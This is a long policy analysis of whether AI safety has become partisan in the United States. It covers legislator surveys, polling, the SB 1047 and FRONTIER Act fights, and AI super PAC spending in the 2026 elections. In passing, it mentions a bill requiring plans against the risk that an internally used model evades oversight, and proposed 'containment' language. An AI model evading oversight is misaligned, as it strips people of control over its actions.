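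The researchers also surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. They emailed all 7,355 legislators they could reach, and 129 offices in 44 states replied, a response rate of about 2%.

| Opinion of state legislators | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Government should formally regulate AI | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in personalized recommendations | 53% | 48% |
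| Risks outweigh benefits in policing | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

The parties worried about AI to a similar degree but differed over regulation, most of all over policing and weapons, where they already disagreed. Only about 43 of the respondents were Democrats, so chance alone could shift a Democratic figure by 15 points. Legislators who answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. The survey is therefore better evidence of where the large gaps were than of their exact size.

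In the survey, 45% of legislators favored making companies assess the risks of certain AI products, with no significant difference between the parties. That is encouraging for groups that want mandatory testing, but Jacobson and colleagues warn that agreement on light rules can be a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may accept a weak rule as a step toward stricter ones, while Republicans may accept it to prevent stricter ones. An adviser who helps pass a disclosure law with votes from both parties can't assume the same legislators will support mandatory tests.

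### Two bills in Colorado

In 2021 Colorado considered a bill on discrimination in insurance pricing, including pricing that relies on AI. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for major exemptions. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote.

A year later, the same state considered a bill that paused new purchases of facial recognition technology by police and public schools, set interim rules and created a group to develop permanent ones. All six academics who gave evidence supported it. Only two witnesses opposed it, one from a security industry association and one from Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition software. The bill passed with votes from some Republicans, including some who had spoken against the insurance bill.

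Supporters of neutral advising could easily credit the academics, but the bills differed in several other ways.

| | Insurance pricing, 2021 | Facial recognition, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Academic witnesses | None | Six, all in favor |
| Whose use of AI the bill restricted | Private companies | Police and public schools |
| Users of the technology | United in opposition | Divided |
| Main problem under discussion | Discrimination | Discrimination, among several others |
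| Policy areas | Insurance and consumer protection | Policing and education |

Any of these differences could have won Republican votes. Republicans who dislike regulating business may be glad to restrict the government's use of facial recognition. The association of police chiefs wanted a pause on purchases, which made the bill safer to support. Clearview AI was a young company with little lobbying experience, while the insurers had plenty. We can't tell from two bills which of these differences mattered. Jacobson and colleagues also studied only bills that became law, so they would have missed a bill that lost on a party-line vote despite many academic supporters.

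Even if the academics did make the difference, the case wouldn't favor keeping quiet about policy, since all six supported the bill. It would suggest that experts can argue for a strict law without losing every Republican, provided they aren't campaigning for a party. The survey partly supports this. Legislators of both parties ranked academics second among seven groups worth listening to on AI's ethical and social effects, but on AI policy in general, Republicans ranked academics lower than Democrats did and private companies much higher.

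### Leicht's claim that neutral experts are gone

By early 2025, some people thought AI safety had become too partisan for neutral advising to work. Leicht argues in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that the successes of 2023 depended on politicians knowing little about AI and admitting it. They welcomed experts who could explain the subject, and the experts could add their own warnings. Two years later, politicians believed they understood AI and wanted to know whose side an expert was on.

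Leicht's main example is the fight over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener. It would have regulated models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a company whose model caused a catastrophe. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it. By then, many researchers and organizations had taken public positions on it. Leicht points out that an aide can find those positions with one search and may then discount advice from the experts who took them.

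Leicht also argues that Republicans associated "safety" with President Biden's attempts to regulate technology. He writes that a politician's first reaction to a proposal is often to ask whether the other side wanted the same thing last year, so a clever argument about national security comes too late.

Leicht thinks this left AI safety "Dem-coded enough to suffer political retaliation" but without the usual compensation, which is that a party normally carries out the policies it is known for when it returns to power. Democrats hardly campaigned on AI safety and said little when Vice President Vance disowned it in Paris. The field also couldn't easily rely on quiet deals between the parties, because those work best for policies that cost little. If a policy is expensive, one party can win votes by attacking it publicly.

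The fight over SB 1047 supports only part of this argument. A Democrat wrote the bill and a Democrat vetoed it. Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House, opposed it, while Elon Musk, who was then campaigning for Trump, supported it. People can therefore infer an expert's opinion about regulation from their position on the bill, but very little about their party. An expert who takes a position gives up policy neutrality, which most advisers never fully had, but keeps most of their party neutrality. A Republican who dislikes all technology regulation may not care about the distinction, but Senator Hawley, a Republican who has proposed mandatory tests himself, might count support for SB 1047 in the expert's favor.

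Leicht's heading, "No More Neutral Experts", also goes further than his evidence. He describes prominent advocates with known positions. An institute that never took a side on the bill has no such record, although it may suffer by association with people who did. He gives no count of offices that turned experts away, so his essay is best read as an informed observer's account of Washington at one moment.

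Leicht is more persuasive about attempts to escape a party label. Many advocates responded to Trump's victory by talking about "AI security" instead of "AI safety". Leicht expects officials to notice when the same person returns under a new title with the same proposals. He writes that advocates can win support from both parties only by giving up something the other side dislikes. He suggests that the field might even distance itself from state AI bills and avoid alliances with environmentalists against data centers.

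The Idaho case is consistent with this. A new description of the problem helped win over the opponents, but the sponsor also removed the requirement they disliked, giving up part of the policy as Leicht recommends. The new description matched what remained. Advisers who want to reach skeptical Republicans may therefore need to decide which proposals they could drop, which is harder than deciding what to call them.

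### When opponents assign a side

Opponents can cast a group as partisan even if it has made no concessions and allied with no one. In October 2025 David Sacks, who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that the company was frightening governments into passing rules that would hurt smaller competitors. He also accused it of working through Democratic states such as California. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of policies on which the company agreed with the administration.

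Anthropic sells AI models, so officials have good reason to ask whether a rule it supports would help its business. But Sacks's charge that warnings about catastrophic risk are a sales strategy does more damage to groups that have nothing to sell. An aide who believes it could conclude that an institute giving similar warnings is either naive or paid, whatever the institute's policy on corporate money and even if Sacks never mentioned it.

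In 2025, during its legal battle with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed documents from several nonprofits that had criticized it, including the advocacy group Encode and a watchdog called the Midas Project. It wanted to know whether Musk, who owns a competing AI company, was behind them. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, denied that Musk funded the group and objected that OpenAI had also asked for private messages about SB 53, a California bill that required frontier developers to publish their safety plans. OpenAI answered that it was fair to ask about Encode's funding because the group had filed a brief supporting Musk's side in the case.

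Encode had given OpenAI an opening by filing the brief, and a purely advisory group would have been less exposed. But the demand for messages about a bill shows that lobbying can also draw attention from a company's lawyers, even when the group lobbies both parties. A small nonprofit has to pay lawyers and spend time responding whether or not the suspicion is justified, so, as in the model of reputational attack, even a false charge can be useful to a company.

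Experts can also damage each other's standing by disagreeing in public. A reader of Leicht's essay pointed to research on the American debate over banning nuclear tests. Scientists who wanted a ban used their expertise to argue for it. Equally qualified scientists then questioned whether a ban was feasible or worthwhile, which weakened the case for it and made the public less likely to see scientists as objective. AI researchers disagree at least as openly about how dangerous AI is, so a legislator who wants a credentialed opponent of safety rules can find one.

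### What voters think in late 2026

Most Republicans aren't rejecting AI safety, which suggests that voters don't see it as a Democratic issue. In October 2026, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025, while only 12% wanted less. Republicans were more likely than independents to want more regulation.

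*Trump and AI*, a September survey of 1,007 likely voters, allows a more direct test because its questions covered the president as well as the policy. The table combines the two polls.

| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want more regulation of AI (Navigator Research) | 74% | 56% | 61% |
| Put safety ahead of innovation in AI (*Trump and AI*) | 80% | 77% | 73% |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy (*Trump and AI*) | 4% | 15% | 40% |
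| Approve of Trump's handling of his job (*Trump and AI*) | 4% | 32% | 77% |

Trump has pushed for rapid development of AI, yet Republicans put safety first almost as often as Democrats do. Their approval of his AI policy is 37 points below their overall approval of him. But only 18% disapprove of the policy, and the 42% who aren't sure could still adopt his position if he makes AI a bigger part of his message. The survey document doesn't name the pollster, so its exact figures deserve some caution, but its main result matches the other polls.

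Polls disagree about which party voters trust on AI. Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026) reports a New York Times/Siena poll in which 42% trusted Republicans more and 40% trusted Democrats more, a difference within the margin of error. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found Democrats ahead, 42% to 29%. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* also found a significant Democratic advantage.

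Different questions and samples may explain part of this. Many voters also haven't decided which party they prefer on AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 13% volunteered that there was no difference between the parties, and 16% gave no opinion, the highest share for any of the poll's seven issues. Only 4% gave no opinion on the economy or on immigration. Democrats also led on the other six issues, so their lead on AI may partly reflect an unpopular president. It is too early to call AI a Democratic issue on this evidence.

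The parties' voters differ more when a question mentions China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the American lead. A proposal to test models might therefore keep its Republican support, but a proposal for the United States to pause development alone might lose much of it. Advisers who tell both parties how a rule would affect competition with China will be addressing a concern many voters already have.

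These polls offer neutral groups some encouragement. Navigator's respondents most trusted independent experts outside both government and the industry to regulate AI. In a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). But words like "independent" and "bipartisan" appeal to almost everyone, and respondents didn't have to say which experts they considered independent. They might disagree sharply about a named institute.

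### Where the politicians stand

Voters' agreement helps an adviser only if politicians respond to it, and voters doubt that politicians do. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, most respondents said that neither the Trump administration nor Congress was taking AI's risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

Politicians have not divided neatly by party either. Rothschild describes Trump's approach to AI as fast and unrestrained, other Republicans' views as more nuanced, and Democrats as lacking a shared plan. Saunders sorts political elites into four groups, with critics and supporters of AI in each party. Democratic critics include Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, while Newsom is among the party's supporters of AI. Hawley and Steve Bannon are Republican critics, and Vance and Sacks are Republican supporters. Saunders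 stresses that these groups describe politicians, donors and activists, and that ordinary voters may not divide the same way.

The map also shows why the labels "pro-AI" and "anti-AI" don't reliably predict a politician's position on safety policy. Saunders lists Alex Bores among the pro-AI Democrats, yet Leading the Future campaigned against him for supporting regulation. A politician can like the technology and still want strict tests for it. Critics of AI can also agree about the danger without agreeing on a remedy. Hawley and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, both attack the power of technology companies, but Khan used competition law to challenge mergers, while Hawley's bills concern social media. An adviser who builds a coalition of critics from both parties may find that its members disagree when someone has to write the bill.

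Whether voters will eventually follow politicians into opposing camps depends on how party divisions form, and political scientists disagree about that. Edward Carmines and James Stimson argue that party leaders took opposing positions on race in the 1960s and voters followed them. Saunders and Alan Abramowitz argue that voters' own opinions mattered at least as much, because people moved to the party that already matched their views once the parties' differences became clear. A determined president could make AI safety partisan within a few years if Carmines and Stimson are right, but it would be harder if Saunders and Abramowitz are, because people who want safety rules are currently spread across both parties. Republicans' poll answers so far fit Saunders and Abramowitz's account better, but a few polls from one autumn can't settle the dispute.

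Evidence from other countries shows a clearer division between left and right, though on the narrower subject of AI and work. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used an AI model to find the 5,317 speeches that linked AI to work and to classify the speakers' views, then checked samples of the model's decisions by hand.

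Among speeches with a clear view, about nine in ten from radical-left parties described AI as a threat to work. Between 80% and 86% of speeches from liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical-right parties described it as an opportunity, and about a third mentioned a threat. Social democrats mentioned opportunities and threats about equally. But no party family talked about AI and work much more than the others, so no family clearly owned the issue.

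Parties of the left and right have argued about jobs and employers for more than a century, so Jacobson and colleagues would expect them to fight over this kind of policy. Speeches about dangerous capabilities or loss of control might divide the parties less. Chueri and Törnberg also found that governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to present AI as an opportunity, even after controlling for ideology. Some of the American division may therefore depend on which party holds the White House. A Democratic president who wanted credit for economic growth might also lose interest in strict rules, and Republicans in opposition might become more concerned about the risks.

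As of late 2026, AI safety is only partly identified with one party in the United States. The White House associates it with Democrats most strongly, Congress less so, and voters least. A neutral adviser who finds the administration closed to safety arguments can still reach Republicans in Congress and tell them that most of their voters want safety rules.

### Whether politicizing AI weakens a campaign

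One experiment suggests that an advocate who risks a party fight to gain a larger and more active following might not get one. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI, automation and jobs by a fictitious politician, and others read nothing. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three real online petitions, which matched the three statements.

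| Statement | Change in share wanting politicians to intervene | Change in share willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 2.6 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Balanced | 4 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
| Pessimistic | 6.7 points higher | No significant change |

Of those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The researchers conclude that politicizing AI reduces mobilization, and suggest this is one reason parties have avoided the subject. Statements tended to weaken people's existing opinions. For example, pessimists who read the optimistic statement became less worried about jobs, and optimists who read the pessimistic one became more worried. People without a clear prior opinion accounted for most of the fall in willingness to sign the petition.

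For a safety campaign, the details are less discouraging than that conclusion. The pessimistic statement, which is closest to what such a campaign would say, made people more favorable to government action without making them less willing to sign a petition. The balanced statement mostly reduced signatures for the optimistic petition, which a safety group wouldn't mind. The optimistic statement reduced signatures for the pessimistic petition by 2.3 points, so a safety group has more reason to worry about the industry's messages than about its own. But the pessimistic statement didn't make people more willing to sign either, which is disappointing for a group that hopes to recruit activists by alarming people.

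All these effects were small and probably brief. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the effects on policy opinions had disappeared. About 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. The researchers couldn't link those signatures to the statements people had read.

The experiment varied what the politician said about AI but not the politician's party, so it doesn't show what happens when AI becomes a party's issue. A Republican who hears a warning from a Democratic senator may react quite differently from one who hears it from an invented politician. The statements were also about jobs, and the researchers collected their data before AI became a major subject in American elections. The results are still a reason to doubt that political attention automatically creates activists.

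### What happened with climate change

Climate change, which now divides Americans by party, is the example AI advocates most often fear repeating. Researchers disagree about who caused the division, and each explanation has different implications for AI groups.

Supporters of the rule against taking up unrelated causes partly blame climate activists who campaigned on many other issues for making climate change partisan. If that was the main reason, AI safety advocates could keep their own issue from becoming partisan by avoiding unrelated causes.

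Others emphasize industry or party leaders, and *Up and Down With… Polarisation?* (Leifeld and Fisher, 2025) discusses both. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway have documented how particular interests exploited ideological differences to block climate action. If industry was mainly responsible, careful behavior won't protect AI groups, because companies can divide the parties anyway. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula found instead that Republican voters took cues from Democratic politicians and moved the other way. If those cues were the main cause, prominent allies can be a problem. Leicht's *Seductive Salience* questions whether getting Bernie Sanders to talk about AI safety is a win, and this finding gives one reason for doubt, since Sanders might persuade Democrats while teaching Republicans that the subject belongs to their opponents.

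These explanations can all be partly true. Companies may spread doubts that party leaders then repeat, and activists may give both of them examples to attack. Whatever started the division, an adviser needs to know whether it is permanent.

Leifeld and Fisher compared two views of political polarization. In one, politicians' beliefs have steadily moved apart and become part of their identity. In the other, politicians exaggerate their differences when it helps them rally supporters, then turn to something else. The researchers examined 1,150 testimonies to Congress and 5,256 articles from newspapers in four politically competitive states between 2013 and early 2017. They recorded who agreed or disagreed with nine claims about climate change and measured how sharply the speakers divided into camps over time.

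Polarization rose and fell during these years without a steady trend, which fits the second view. The peaks followed domestic political events, such as disputes over a national policy, while extreme weather and other outside events made little difference. The researchers think this is because politicians need an opponent to blame, and they can blame the other party for a new regulation but not for a storm.

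If AI follows the climate pattern, a serious accident might leave both parties willing to listen, and the fight would begin when one party proposed a response. This differs from a common expectation that the accident itself would push AI into party politics. A neutral adviser would have a short period between the accident and the first proposal to brief both sides. It would help to have a draft bill ready that legislators from both parties could introduce together, since neither party would then have an obvious opponent to blame.

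The study covers less than four years, and climate change had divided the parties long before 2013, so it can't show how the division began. Public disagreement can also fade while private beliefs stay far apart. Leifeld and Fisher cite surveys in which Democratic and Republican voters moved apart on climate change almost continuously for nearly 50 years. An AI group that loses access to Republican offices during a public fight may be able to return when the fight dies down, but only if Republican voters haven't changed their minds by then.

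## What AI campaigns and election spending have achieved

On July 1, 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. Advocates of AI safeguards have had no clearer success, and they achieved this one without backing any candidates.

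The ban was so broad that groups with little in common had their own reasons to fight it. The National Conference of State Legislatures called it an overreach that would endanger children's privacy and could disrupt investment in infrastructure. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* describes a campaign against the ban that involved Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and Accountable Tech. Leicht describes the alliance as ranging from loyal Democrats to the populist right.

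The margin makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, had agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn to shorten it. When Blackburn abandoned the deal, the moratorium no longer had enough votes, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. Many Republican governors also wanted to keep their states' power to legislate, and Republican senators probably cared more about the governors' views than about an advocacy group's.

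The vote weakens Leicht's argument that the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed opposition organized by safety funders as manufactured. ARI had support from one of the field's main funders and campaigned openly, and the senators still voted against the moratorium. But ARI was one group among many, so the vote is only weak evidence of what would happen if safety groups led such a campaign alone.

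The coalition's members only had to agree that the moratorium was bad, which is much easier than agreeing on what an AI law should contain. Still, blocking the moratorium had practical consequences, because by June 2026 California, New York and Illinois had frontier safety laws of the kind it could have made unenforceable.

### The fight over the Great American AI Act

Preemption returned in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, together with two more members from each party, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft offered federal safety rules in return for limits on state laws.

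The draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would have required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. It defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The plan would also have had to cover the security of unreleased models, the response to serious incidents, and the danger that a model used inside the company might evade oversight. Violations could have cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

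The draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, but they could still have regulated how people use and deploy the models. Trahan's office said the draft would turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal rules, and that state attorneys general could help enforce them.

ARI started advertising against Trahan on June 1, three days before the draft came out. Its president, Brad Carson, said the technology industry and the Trump administration "would love to see a Democrat push forward their plan" (MacKenzie, *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*). Trahan is a leading House Democrat on AI regulation (Axios, *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*, 2026). Her support made preemption look like a bipartisan compromise, which helps explain why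 ARI targeted an apparent ally.

Carson also objected to the draft's substance, arguing that it would turn the existing state rules, which other states could build on, into a limit no state could exceed. States had acted on technology while Congress stalled, and he thought Congress could pass safeguards without taking away their power to act. Many others agreed. More than 40 civil society groups wrote to Trahan before the draft appeared. Afterwards, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter organized by a Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican with ARI, according to the Office of State Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to loss of control but opposed preemption.

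The advertisements were much cruder than these arguments. MASSterList's *Keller on states rights and a bizarre AI battle*, a critical column, describes two of them, which had a six-figure budget. One moved from footage of 1960s civil rights marches to the claim that "AI oligarchs" wanted to undo those rights and that Trahan was on their side. The other played "Amazing Grace" over headlines that linked chatbots to a suicide and a school shooting.

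Those headlines concern products already in use, and the draft left states free to regulate use. A viewer would have misunderstood what Trahan was proposing. ARI could reply that the line between development and use is unclear, since a state rule about how companies train chatbots to respond to suicidal teenagers might count as regulating development. But Carson was more careful in a newspaper article, acknowledging that the draft preserved many state rules on deployed AI and that Trahan was right to want federal standards.

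Trahan replied that the draft took the toughest state laws and applied them nationally. She had called the 2025 moratorium "morally bankrupt". She faced only token opposition for re-election, so the ads were unlikely to unseat her. According to the column, the ads could do little except alienate an ally or frighten anyone else who wanted to work with Republicans.

Leicht makes a similar criticism. He accepts that opposing preemption was a reasonable bet, but points out that the ads never mentioned the draft's safety provisions. ARI launched the ads before the text was public, but continued the campaign afterwards. Leicht worries that a legislator who cares about frontier safety, but disagrees with the safety groups on other technology questions and wants to try a compromise, may avoid AI after seeing what happened to Trahan. He also wonders how many cosponsors the campaign scared off, though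 he thinks the draft would probably have failed anyway.

All six sponsors of the draft introduced a revised version of its frontier provisions as the FRONTIER Act on July 23, so the campaign had driven none of them away. But LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed only those six in early September. The ads may have deterred new sponsors, or the bill may have failed to attract them for other reasons.

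### What the campaign changed in the bill

The FRONTIER Act requires independent audits, incident reports and risk-management plans from the largest developers (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). One sponsor, Scott Peters, credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with improving the draft. Carson was pleased that the sponsors had addressed some of the critics' main concerns.

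By ARI's standards, though, the revision was mixed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* says the sponsors now intended to override only state laws on catastrophic risk, but loose drafting might let courts apply the bill more widely. The override had no end date, whereas the draft's would have expired after three years. It would also take effect immediately, while the private auditors meant to replace state oversight might take years to establish. The bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations, and it let developers decide whether to release a high-risk model, although the government could halt the deployment.

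ARI's contribution to these changes is hard to determine. Obernolte had invited comments when he published the draft, and a revision was always likely. Industry also gave its views, with TechNet, a network of technology executives, calling the draft a constructive starting point. The campaign can be credited only with being part of a large, organized response to which the sponsors paid some attention.

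Congress hasn't acted on the draft as a whole, and the FRONTIER Act made little visible progress. The House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that its cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam was pressing in August for a September committee session and for new language on containing AI systems. By mid-September, committees had approved 11 AI bills but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills in September. Bills that haven't passed expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and their sponsors then have to start again.

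### The primary in New York's 12th district

The two big AI networks' most expensive contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Public First supported Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's frontier safety law. Leading the Future spent heavily to stop him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

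Published accounts give different figures for the spending because they count different things.

| Source | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Sledge | Both networks, for and against Bores | $21.3 million |
| Stan | Leading the Future, against Bores | More than $8.1 million |
| Stan | Public First, for Bores | About $15 million |
| Leicht | Money for Bores, without naming the spenders | $19 million |

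Most of the gap disappears when Leading the Future's spending is subtracted from Sledge's total. If Leading the Future spent $8.1 million, that leaves $13.2 million for Public First, almost exactly the amount implied by Citation Needed's tally of Public First's spending by race. Stan's $15 million is a little higher, perhaps because it includes another committee or later filings. Leicht's $19 million is too high for Public First alone, so it may include other supporters' money. Public First probably spent between $13 million and $15 million on Bores, which would bring the two networks' combined spending to between $21 million and $23 million.

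Leading the Future's target, Bores, lost to Lasher. But Lasher had been the favorite from the start and might have won without the group's help, and the industry's money didn't produce a nominee who opposed AI safety. Because voters weren't choosing for or against safeguards, the result is weak evidence of how popular safeguards are.

Public First spent more and lost. Bores would probably have been a more active ally than an ordinary supporter of regulation, because he had already written a law regulating AI. Hall and Deardorff's theory suggests that a legislator's effort can matter as much as a vote. Still, a more active ally seems a small gain for more than $13 million when another candidate with similar aims was likely to win.

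According to Leicht, campaign operatives defended the spending on the grounds that leaving Bores undefended would have let Leading the Future claim it could end the career of anyone who regulated AI. Fairshake had won a similar reputation for the crypto industry in 2024. If the operatives are right, Public First was paying to reassure other legislators, and one lost primary can't show whether it succeeded. The race also made Bores better known and drew national attention to technology money in elections.

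### The midterm results

In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. They took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from the Republicans, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). They won a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932.

Reports on technology money in these elections often combine AI spending with spending by cryptocurrency supporters, which was about twice as large. The most commonly reported totals are related as follows.

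| Total | What it includes |
|---|---|
| $250 million | Crypto and AI super PACs, primaries and general election (White) |
| $170 million | Crypto's share of that total (White) |
| $79 million | AI super PACs only, in 68 House and Senate races (Stan) |
| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First only, primaries only (Sledge) |

The two networks put 42% of their primary spending into the fight over Bores. Both then became more cautious. In late October, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million left. An earlier tally by Citation Needed put Public First's spending at $23.3 million.

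By the morning after the election, news organizations had called 12 competitive races in which crypto or AI groups had spent money, and the groups' side had lost nine of them, according to White (2026) in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. White's *Election results* counts a race as competitive if forecasters rated it a toss-up or as only leaning toward one party. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the nine losses. That total is a poor measure of how the AI groups did, because more than $64 million of it came from crypto interests trying to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate in Ohio.

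AI groups had spent in nine of the 12 races. The amounts include primary spending on candidates who went on to compete in November.

| Race | AI money | Result in November |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1 to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
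| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Marques lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R); Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
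| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |
| Iowa, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Hinson lost |
| Kansas, Senate | AI groups: $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Marshall lost |

Leading the Future lost both of its races in this table, while Public First won two of three. The candidates' party explains these results better than their views on AI, although Public First called the elections a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. AI groups supported eight Republicans in these races and seven lost, including Public First's candidate in Alabama. Public First won in Colorado by opposing a Republican in a very good year for Democrats. Its other winner, Ricketts, got far more help from Fairshake, which spent $13.5 million against his opponent, than from Public First.

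Reporters and advocates disagree about how much AI influenced the voting. Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centers played a part in key races. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided some local contests but not the election as a whole, and Hiscott and Hendrycks think its effect on the congressional results is unclear. Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, which is strong evidence of opposition to them. But people can oppose a nearby data center because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills without having an opinion about testing frontier models.

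### Why win rates say little

Bloomberg reported that 10 of the 17 candidates Public First backed had won. Tomorrow Together, a committee that supports candidates who want to regulate AI and data centers, won all six of its races. These results are weak evidence of the groups' influence without an estimate of how the candidates would have done on their own.

If a hypothetical group supported 17 candidates and its money had no effect, the number expected to win would still depend heavily on which candidates it picked.

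| The 17 candidates | Expected winners |
|---|---|
| All have a 50% chance | 8.5 |
| 8 have a 95% chance and 9 have a 50% chance | 12.1 |
| 9 Democrats have an 80% chance and 8 Republicans have a 20% chance | 8.8 |

Ten winners would be slightly better than expected in the top and bottom rows and disappointing in the middle one. The bottom row roughly shows how a group that backs both parties would do in a wave election. The Democrats it backs do well and the Republicans it backs do badly, so its win rate mostly reflects how it divided its support between the parties.

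Seventeen races are too few to show whether the money worked, even with a perfect forecast. If every race were an even contest and the money did nothing, the group would still back 10 or more winners about 31% of the time. Luck plays a larger part in real elections, because a national swing moves many races together.

Groups can raise their win rates by backing candidates who are almost certain to win. White describes how crypto committees do this with fairly small sums, which rewards friendly legislators and makes the committees look powerful. Fairshake advertised 86 winners in 93 races. Its candidates won all 74 races where they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and about half of its money went to candidates who lost.

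Giving money to a safe candidate can still help a group. The winner may answer its calls or feel more comfortable supporting its bill, and a network that wants to influence politicians' incentives may care more about that than about changing who wins. These effects would show up in how members vote and what they work on, but the members elected in November haven't taken office yet. A better test would compare legislators who received AI money with similar legislators who didn't, before and after the donations.

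Election spending may achieve more in primaries, since voters can't use party labels to choose between candidates. Crypto groups spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million of it went to winners. AI groups, however, spent the most primary money on the campaign for Bores.

### Side effects of the spending

Leading the Future's money gave its opponents a line of attack. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won. Democrats won almost everywhere that year, so nobody can tell how many votes the nickname changed, but candidates who expect such attacks have a reason to refuse the industry's help. Even OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

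Counterspending made the elections more expensive for both sides. Leicht reports that many early donors were unhappy to see their money drawn into an escalating fight that mainly benefited campaign professionals. ARI's six-figure campaign over preemption cost a small fraction of what Public First spent on Bores, and it preceded real changes to a bill. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because ARI was opposing a proposal and Public First was trying to win a seat, but it suggests that donors should hold election spending to a higher standard than issue advocacy.

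Leicht reported in the summer that the spending had led politicians to avoid AI, but some evidence from the autumn suggests otherwise. According to Hashim, Democrats repeatedly called AI a priority, and some mentioned it in their victory speeches. The two accounts may describe different politicians, since a candidate in a close race has more reason to keep quiet about AI than a party leader who has just won a majority.

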